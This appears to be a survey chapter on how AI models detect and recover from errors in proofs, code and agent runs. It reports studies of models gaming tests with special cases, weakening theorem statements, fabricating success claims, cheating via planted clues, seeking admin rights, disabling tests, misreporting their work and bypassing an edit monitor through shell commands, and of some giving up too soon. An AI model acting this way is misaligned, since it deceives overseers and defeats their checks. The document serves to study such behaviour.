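The task asked only for the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof, so the model hadn't proved even the special case. But a complete proof of the narrower statement would also have passed Lean's check. The model wrote in its reasoning that the change "significantly distorts the original statement", and a monitor that read the reasoning caught it. In another case, the model wrote as if it were faithfully translating a well-known inequality, but its Lean code stated only that "True" is true. The monitor missed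 this because it saw the reasoning but not the code.

The simplest defence is to keep the model from changing the theorem statement. Klingner and colleagues took only the proof from each model's output and attached it to the original theorem. For high-risk cases, The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator, a tool that checks the proof in isolation against a statement the user wrote separately. The reference also advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, meaning that they might exploit bugs or mislead the reader about what they prove.

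None of these tools can check whether the original Lean statement matches what its author meant. If someone misreads "£2 each" as £2 a box and writes that into the theorem, Lean will correctly check proofs of the wrong problem. Such mistakes are common in automatically translated problems. When Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of unsolved problems from existing Lean datasets, over 80% were mistranslated. Repeated failure can therefore be a reason to escalate to a person, who may notice that the statement is wrong while the model keeps trying to prove it.

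### Do failed attempts count against a proof?

If the statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, earlier failures don't make the proof any weaker, because the kernel checks every step of it independently of the drafts. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system that proved problem B4 of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean after five rounds of revision, while ten rounds of independent attempts had failed. The failures do give some indication of how hard the problem was for the system.

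The history matters more when the verifier is a language model, because a long search gives wrong proofs many chances to slip through. Suppose a panel wrongly accepts 1% of flawed proofs and makes each mistake independently. After 200 flawed attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Real searches are safer than this because many flawed proofs are easy to reject and a panel tends to make its mistakes on the same few. Still, someone judging a proof that only language models have checked should ask how many candidates the system tried before one passed.

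## How are errors handled in code?

Running a program gives a model evidence of its errors that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A compiler rejects malformed code, a crash usually comes with a line number, and a test compares the program's output with a known answer. This evidence is weaker than Lean's, because tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. Code can also delete a file or send a message, and those effects remain after the attempt ends.

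### Repair or a fresh program?

By 2023, many systems returned failed tests to the model and asked for a corrected program. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether this worked better than writing the same total number of programs from scratch. For each program that failed, the model explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs per problem and repaired each once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote 2 programs and tried 10 repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. The gains were small partly because problems with easily repaired programs also tend to be easy to solve with a fresh attempt.

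The main limit on GPT-4's ability to repair its code was how well it diagnosed the errors. Olausson and colleagues had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time when it used the programmers' explanations, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were plainly inaccurate. Some of the programmers' explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did.

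Results from 2026 suggest repair has become more competitive for capable models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each of 164 short Python problems. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts, solving 79.9% compared with 76.8% with repair. The fresh attempts used random sampling and the repairs did not, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

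In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured the effect of showing a model its failed program separately from the effect of test feedback. After a failure, the model received the original problem alone, the problem with its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, or all of this plus the failing test's output. With up to eight retries, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model solved 74.9% of problems when it saw only the original problem. It solved 68.8% when it also saw its failed program, and adding the test output didn't change that rate. Across three model sizes, models that saw their failed code wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they didn't see it.

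At 7 billion parameters, the difference in success was too small to distinguish from chance. The penalty shrank as models' first attempts improved, presumably because a better first program is a better basis for the next one.

### What a failed test reveals

Suppose a program for the pen problem doesn't subtract the broken pens. It runs without crashing but returns £192, and the test fails with a message giving the expected answer, £162. This message shows that the answer is wrong, but not which line is responsible. If a variable name had been misspelled instead, the error message would have identified both the name and the line. In Arimbur's experiments, models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of wrong outputs.

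Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, express this difference in bits. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of n lines, finding it takes log₂ n bits of information, or 5 bits for 32 lines. A bare pass or fail provides at most one. A trace, which records the values that variables took during the run, can provide more:

I(L; pass or fail) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

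Here L is the faulty line, and I is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about L. The order holds because the trace determines the output, and the output determines whether the test passes. These amounts limit what the model could learn, but the model may not use all of the information.

Adnan and Kuhn tested traces on problems that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve after one attempt and five repairs. The models then wrote up to six more programs for each problem, either all fresh or in a new repair loop that added the recorded values to the failed code. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, repair with traces solved 299 of the 1,014 failed problems, and fresh programs solved 227. With traces, the models also resubmitted unchanged code in 8% of repairs instead of 28%.

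On LiveCodeBench's algorithmic problems, the model solved 22 of 449 failures using execution traces and 29 by writing fresh programs, a difference that could be due to chance. A trace can reveal a mistake in implementing a sound plan, but if the model has chosen the wrong algorithm, the trace just shows that algorithm running as written.

In 27.8% of the LiveCodeBench failures, the program already passed every test the model could see and failed only hidden ones. The benchmark told the model that a hidden test had failed, but in ordinary work there may be no hidden tests, and the model would have submitted a wrong program. (Tests can also be faulty in the opposite way, so that no honest solution passes.)

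### Recoveries that succeed and recoveries that fail

An agent working on a real project gets many more signals than one test result, but can also misread them in more ways. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of agents built on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents worked through a command line and passed only if the machine ended in the right state. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people reviewed the labels and made the final decisions.

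Errors were common even in the 610 successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful ones took 12. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% of the failed runs before the point after which they never recovered.

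The last comparison exaggerates the difference in how agents behaved. A successful run never passes the point of no recovery, so the agent has the whole run in which to respond. In failed runs, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point of no recovery, and about 16 for the first outward sign of the error. Many agents therefore had little to respond to while recovery was still possible.

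In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder before Git, the version-control program, reported at step 23 that the folder was not a repository. Zhao and colleagues put the point of no recovery at step 6. The term means only that the agent did not recover after that step, though it might still have done so by moving the files.

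The failed runs continued in five main ways after that point:

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

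Agents wasted the most steps when they repaired the wrong problem. They had noticed that something was wrong but kept making plausible fixes for the wrong cause. Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs where it wasn't the main behavior, and 84% of it began at or after the point of no recovery.

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent made the decisive error because it ignored, forgot or misread information it needed and already had. In 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or ability. One agent, for example, misread the message "sudo: not found", which means that a program for running commands as an administrator is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and created it somewhere else.

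Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a recovery, because successful ones are usually short. But harder errors probably take longer to fix, so a fixed limit would stop some recoveries that would have worked. It would be safer to have the agent recheck its diagnosis after 5 steps than to make it stop.

### Finding the point where a run was lost

If an agent is pursuing the wrong cause, restarting it could help, provided the restart comes early enough. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when this was by rerunning failed attempts from intermediate steps. They define the value of a run after step t, written V(hₜ), as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with its remaining budget. A restart is better when

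R(x, B − t) > V(hₜ)

where R is the chance that a fresh run of task x succeeds in the steps left from a budget of B. Suppose an agent has used 20 of its 100 steps and has a 15% chance of success if it continues. If a fresh run would succeed within 80 steps 45% of the time, the agent should restart.

One study examined 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues reported in Python projects. For each run, software rebuilt the state at many steps and let the agent continue from each one repeatedly, about 331 times in total. Restarting as soon as a fresh run was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed raised the estimated success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57.

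That estimate assumes that the policy never restarts a run that would have succeeded. In a more direct test, Shen and colleagues made 240 real restarts from the measured points. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but well above the estimated 26% for continuing.

Four OpenAI models also read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. Restarting at the marked steps lowered the estimated success rate by 0.03 to 0.08. The researchers directly measured the agent's chance of success before and after 95 marked steps, and it did not fall at 64 of them. The two GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so a system that acted on their marks would have discarded good work. A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of those 10 runs, but the chance of success still did not fall at 5 of the 10 measured steps that the annotator had marked.

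In 35 of the 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while it was reading files. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none did. The search looked ordinary in the record, and the mistake became visible only when the agent acted on its wrong idea.

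In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than at one clear turning point. Even the full procedure found the exact step with the largest fall in only 28% of simulated repetitions.

### Early warning signs

Rerunning each failure hundreds of times is too expensive for everyday use, so a practical system would have to predict failure from the run itself. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. It separated two possible reasons for a warning, that the task is hard and that this attempt is going badly. Only the second is a reason to expect another attempt at the same task to go better.

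After 20,000 tokens, classifiers based on the agent's early actions ranked runs on different tasks slightly better than chance. When the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. A small language model trained for this comparison did no better. The usual score, AUROC across tasks, can be misleading. Predicting each run from the success rate of other attempts at its task gave an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks, even though this method can't distinguish two attempts at the same task.

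Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, stopping at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for the new attempt, which has to explore the code again. In one setting, restarting the lower-scoring half of runs used slightly more tokens than letting every run continue, and solved 20.7% of tasks instead of 28.7%. Continuing did better in 216 of 224 combinations of setting, token limit and restart rule, and tied in seven.

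This is consistent with the gains that Shen and colleagues found, because they measured each run's chance of success by rerunning it, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues had to infer it from a partial record. When Shen and colleagues simulated restarting every run at step 10, the success rate fell too. Some attempts are worth abandoning early, but neither simple classifiers nor strong models reading the record could reliably identify them.

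### Keeping the investigation, discarding the diagnosis

A restart throws away the agent's mistakes along with everything it has learned about the code. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent built on Qwen3-Coder typically made its first edit to the source code 60% of the way through a run. Before that, it mostly read files, reproduced the bug and ran tests.

They took 223 failed runs, restored each to a point shortly before that first edit, and continued it with different kinds of help. They also gave the best plans to agents that started over.

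| What the agent received | Starting point | Tasks recovered, out of 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Restored run | 9 |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | Restored run | 13 |
| A repair plan from a second copy of the model | Restored run | 12 |
| A repair plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | Restored run | 79 |
| The same GPT-5.6 Sol plan | Fresh start | 81 |

The new diagnosis made most of the difference, as it had for Olausson and colleagues in 2023. Keeping the old investigation didn't solve more tasks, but it saved work. Fresh starts needed twice as many model calls and 22% more tokens, although they also had a larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the published fixes for these bugs during training, so its advantage could be smaller on new code.

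A bad plan can also lower the agent's success rate. When a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, wrote the plans for all 500 tasks in the benchmark, the agent solved 43.4% of them in resumed runs, down from 45.6% without help.

Edits from an abandoned run can be worth keeping too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite results from FailFast-RestartSmart, a system that passes those edits to the next attempt. It raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%.

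Command output and file contents remain useful evidence as long as the code hasn't changed. The agent's explanation of the bug is only a conjecture, and Shen's close readings suggest that adopting a wrong one often causes a run to fail. Patel and colleagues propose keeping the observations and hiding the old conjectures, but they have not tested this. In their experiment, resumed agents could still see their old reasoning and recovered almost as many tasks as fresh agents did, so a good new plan can apparently succeed even when the old reasoning is visible.

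An investigation is therefore most worth keeping when it took a lot of work, its observations are still accurate, and a stronger model, a person or a new test result can supply a different diagnosis. There is much less reason to resume it if the same model would only think again. A short function leaves little investigation to save, and Verma's results suggest that hiding the failed program from a weak model is better.

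### Undoing text, files and actions

Going back to an earlier step can involve three kinds of undoing:

| What the error changed | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's context | The software deletes it | Changed files and outside effects |
| A file | The software restores a saved version | The wrong belief in the context, and anything already built from the file |
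| Something that can't be restored, such as a sent message | A further action can only limit the harm | The original effect |

The software has to restore text and files together, or the agent will work from incorrect information about the code. PAUSE restores both and checks them against the recording. It rebuilds the files by rerunning the earlier commands in a fresh container, an isolated, disposable environment.

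Exact restoration can fail even in such an environment. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, because some programs print different values each time. Their containers had no network connection, so no run could affect anything outside its container.

Outside a container, running the commands again could be harmful. If a run sent an email or made a payment, replaying it would do so again, and a restart with no record of the first attempt might too. The results on restarting therefore apply to work that software can reset, and don't show that an agent should restart after it has acted on the outside world.

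An irreversible action leaves only forward repair, such as sending a correction or requesting a refund, and the agent has to keep an accurate record of what it did. If it deleted the only copy of some data, even that may be impossible. It therefore makes sense to check before the action instead of relying on recovery afterwards. Suppose an action has a probability q of being wrong and would then do damage D, and a check catches a share d of such errors at a cost of c. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays when

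q × d × D > c

If an action has a 1% chance of error, a check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile when an error would do damage worth more than 125 times what the check costs. An error in an edit that the software can undo in a second does little damage, so it may be better to let the agent try. Mistakenly deleting a customer database would do enough damage to justify a separate check or escalation to a person.

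PAUSE shows how software can place a check before an action, although Patel and colleagues used it to improve repairs rather than to prevent damage. It blocks the agent's first request to edit source code and lets the agent continue only after another model has supplied a plan. But PAUSE monitors only the editing tool, so it did not intervene when the agent in one of the three systems they tested sometimes changed the source code through shell commands first. A safeguard against irreversible actions would have to cover every way the agent could take them.

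## Do models stop when they cannot succeed?

A model that can't fix an error can stop and say so, but some of the command-line agents that Zhao and colleagues studied fabricated evidence of success instead. Researchers can study this behaviour more directly by giving models tasks that they can't complete honestly.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written specification. For a pen program, a "one-off" change would replace the expected £162 with £142. A "conflicting" change would keep the £162 test and add one that expects £142 for the same input. A program can pass the altered tests only by violating the specification, which the instructions rank above the tests, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

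Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote special cases, such as a pen program that returns £142 only when the input is 12 boxes and 15 broken pens. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, which made two contradictory comparisons succeed. Proving an easier theorem than the one requested is similar. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones.

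The wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating in short problems. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On conflicting versions of LiveCodeBench problems, it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Allowing models several submissions with feedback raised their average cheating rate on the conflicting versions of SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and their average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

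Zhong and colleagues then let the models flag a task for a person, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The prompt had already told the models to stop if they found a flawed test, but without the flag the software kept returning failures and prompting them to continue. An instruction to stop may have little effect if the system gives the model no way to do so.

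### What models disclose

A model that passes an impossible test has broken an instruction, but it has not necessarily hidden anything. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) first ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 36 times on impossible tasks. The model declared the task done in 13 runs, but it disclosed the problem in all 13 reports, for example by saying it had fixed a typo in a test.

Ghosh then tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 3% and Haiku 5.5 on 2%. When they cheated, they always wrote a special case into the program.

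After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cases of cheating, the model disclosed the special case in this report. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases before the request, so without it the user would have seen only a passing program. The omission was not quite a lie, because the two models mostly wrote no text for the user at all, and a run ended as soon as the submission passed.

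Adding one sentence to the prompt also prevented most of the cheating. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times with "This session is recorded" added, and once with "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" added. Success on the original tasks barely changed.

The cheating did not usually follow a long series of failed repairs. In 16 of the 55 instances, the model wrote the special case into the first version of the program, before running any tests. The number of consecutive failures predicted cheating no better than chance, so limiting repair attempts would have prevented little of it. Ghosh did this analysis after seeing the main results. The tasks were also short single-function problems, and agents may behave differently on longer work.

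Final reports are also less dependable in other settings. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention what was left unread.

Some false reports come from checking the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to a different place from the one the user's request depended on, and reported that it was done. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the false claims in that study.

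Agents are more honest about a tool's failure when the tool's response clearly signals it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the rate of dishonest answers to about a tenth of what it had been.

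### Tasks that seem possible

If a test is obviously broken, a model may think its job is to repair it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *CheatBench* by making success look possible.

The assignment makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but a clue in the files leads to someone else's answer. The agent may notice the clue, but following it counts as cheating, even if the agent admits it later.

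In several of these tasks, honest work could never pass the check. In a protein-design task, for example, the checker accepted only sequences planted in a colleague's files. An honest agent would eventually have to submit a design that had not passed and say so. After seven rejected designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, but opened the file in its next action.

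Across ten kinds of task, the average score ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's score to 3% and Fable 5.1's to 13%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only fell from 75% to 59%.

Phan and colleagues also showed that an apparently impossible goal can greatly increase cheating. In a separate chess test, GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of games when the original prompt told it that the test measured its ability to beat the best chess programs, but in 15% when the prompt mentioned "other players" instead. A low cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on another.

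### The evidence-action gap

An agent may also fail to stop when something in its environment blocks the work. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added faults, such as a read-only source folder, to solvable coding tasks. For each fault, they defined what an agent must observe to have enough evidence to know what to do next. With the read-only folder, the agent must have an edit refused and also either see that an administrator owns the folder or fail to change its permissions.

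The evidence-action gap is the difference between what an agent should do given the evidence and what it does. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 to conclude that only a person could restore access. It kept trying to edit the file, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

The researchers ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps. When a fault required outside help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued to the limit. Some agents guessed passwords or tampered with tests. Every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence.

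Agents could already end a run by submitting their work as unverified. Adding a tool for escalating to a person still made a large difference:

| When outside help was needed | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

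Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of these runs. In a separate test, its escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5% when software reminded it of the errors it had already seen and prompted it to review what work was still possible. When escalation led to the fault being fixed, the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. So part of the gap may be due to the model failing to combine the evidence rather than refusing to act on it.

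An escalation also has to help the person who receives it. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 74% of the reports sufficient to act on. Nearly all of them identified the fault and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. Terra rated its own reports highest. It couldn't see which model had written each report, but it may still have favoured its own style.

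### Giving up too soon

Some of the faults that Chen and colleagues added were temporary and cleared after one or two retries. With the escalation tool available, models sometimes handed over an empty solution even though the environment would have recovered. This was rare, happening in ten of about 1,630 runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although a difference of this size could be due to chance.

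A few retries are often worthwhile because they provide evidence about whether the fault is temporary. Suppose half of all faults are temporary, and each retry of a temporary fault works half the time. The chance that the fault is temporary falls to one in three after one failed retry, and to one in nine after three. Inspecting the cause can settle the question sooner. If the agent finds that it lacks permission to write to a folder, retrying the same edit is unlikely to help.

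### Asking for missing information

Sometimes an agent could finish the task if it asked one good question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person answers only those that address one of the gaps.

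The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three runs.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The fall looks so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which had four on average. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs and at least once in three runs 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score.

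The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, a failure that resembles the evidence-action gap.

Asking about everything wastes the person's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore use a harmonic mean, as ProcessBench does, to combine precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps resolved). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps scores 14.5% if only 8% of its questions address a real gap.

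They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raised its expected reward whenever the chance of relevance was above 25%. It also received a reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks.

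Newer models do much better, and the improvement came within a year. On the December 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score 38 and 10. These scores don't match the benchmark's original results, so they are best compared only with each other.

### Questions with no answer

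In ordinary question answering, stopping means declining to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered definitively. Some questions rested on false premises, and others lacked essential information. For example, a mathematics problem might still ask how much money the shop takes but omit the earlier facts about the pens.

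To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy on answerable questions. The models often invented the missing facts. Doubt sometimes appeared in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

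Later work found the same weakness in newer reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, and they wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions, but that training aimed at abstention helped, including on two tests not used in training.

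*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often did not report that a problem was unsolvable, even though they had internal signals of whether it could be solved.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes much of this behaviour to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 despite giving 36 wrong answers. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60, but the second would score 28.

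Agents face the same incentive when training rewards them only for passing tests, because they get full reward for a special case that passes and none for reporting that the task is impossible. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence that such rewards matter. Tülu 3 models, which were released at several stages of training, abstained less after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

The obvious remedy is to give partial credit for stopping. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as declining to answer. Attempting a task then has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if the chance of success is above c. Setting c to 0.8 gives the same threshold as scoring the fallback 0 and making the penalty for a wrong answer four times the reward for a right one.

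In practice, standard reinforcement learning with this reward could teach a model to always give up. In a maze task, a small network learned to go straight to the safe square whenever c was 0.3 or more. At first it rarely reached the goal, so the safe square gave a higher average reward. Once it had almost stopped trying for the goal, it had hardly any successes to learn from.

Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing what training maximises:

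(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The first term therefore gives a very poor score to a model that always gives up, which encourages it to find solutions. The second term discourages errors.

On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that at most two-thirds of the answers the model still gave were right, which is below the 80% threshold, so it was still guessing too often.

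## Does a written correction show what changed the answer?

Suppose a model works out that the shop takes £142, writes "Wait, that is wrong, 12 × 8 is 96", and then answers £162. A reader would naturally infer that the written correction caused the change. Reasoning models often write such corrections. Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses, depending on the test, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models.

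The inference combines two claims. The first is that the correction caused the change, so without it the model would have answered £142. The second is that the correction gives the real reason for the change, in this case that the model recalculated the product. The first can be true without the second. For example, if the question contained a hint that the answer is £162, the hint could lead the model to write the correction, which could then lead it to rework the total.

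Anthropic tested for unstated causes of an answer by adding hints to questions, and notes that written reasoning is not guaranteed to match the process that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a question contained a cue to the answer, usually no step of the reasoning substantially affected the outcome.

### What would count as evidence

A direct test of the causal claim would delete the correction and everything after it, put a neutral sentence in its place, and let the model continue many times. The effect of the correction is then

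P(£162 | correction) − P(£162 | neutral sentence)

If the model reaches £162 in 95% of continuations with the correction and 20% without it, the correction matters a great deal. If the figure is 95% both times, the correction was unnecessary, but it may still have changed the answer in the original run. When it is removed, the model might write another correction a line later, so researchers also have to read the new continuations.

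The causal claim fails if the model reaches £162 without writing any correction. It is also in doubt if the network already favoured £162 before the correction appeared, which is possible given the hidden error signals that Yuan and colleagues found.

### Inserting a mistake

The best-known early test adds a mistake to a model's reasoning instead of removing a correction. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to contain an error. The first model continued from there, and the researchers checked whether its answer changed.

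In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The mistake changed the answer in roughly half of cases on a set of algebra problems, averaged over the places where it could occur, but in only 7% on a set of easy science questions. The model could answer 96% of the science questions without any written reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. It seems to have relied more on the written reasoning for problems that it had trouble answering without it.

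Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They caution that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If someone inserts 86 and the model still answers £162, the model may have noticed the error and corrected it in writing, or may never have used the text. Both count the same in the test, although the first is good error correction. The researchers estimated that at least 80% of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the rest may have needed no correction. Larger models looked less faithful on most tasks, but they may also have been better at spotting the mistakes.

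The same scoring convention appears in later work. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a measure that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and scores the reasoning 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A model that can solve an easy problem without written steps scores 0, however accurate its written steps were. By this convention, the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested would appear to ignore their reasoning, even though they expressed doubt about the planted errors and nearly always recovered.

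### Reading what follows the error

To separate these cases, someone has to read what the model writes next. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, did this for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They took correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted the rest, and had the model finish. When the final answer was still right, annotators sorted the recovery into one of five kinds. With 96 changed to 86 in the pen problem, the five would look like this:

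| What follows the 86 | Classification |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, that's not correct. It is 96." | Faithful |
| The calculation again, with the right result | Faithful |
| The right number, with no comment | Faithful |
| Incoherent text, then the right answer | Unfaithful |
| "So 81 pens are good", with no sign of where the 81 came from | Unfaithful |

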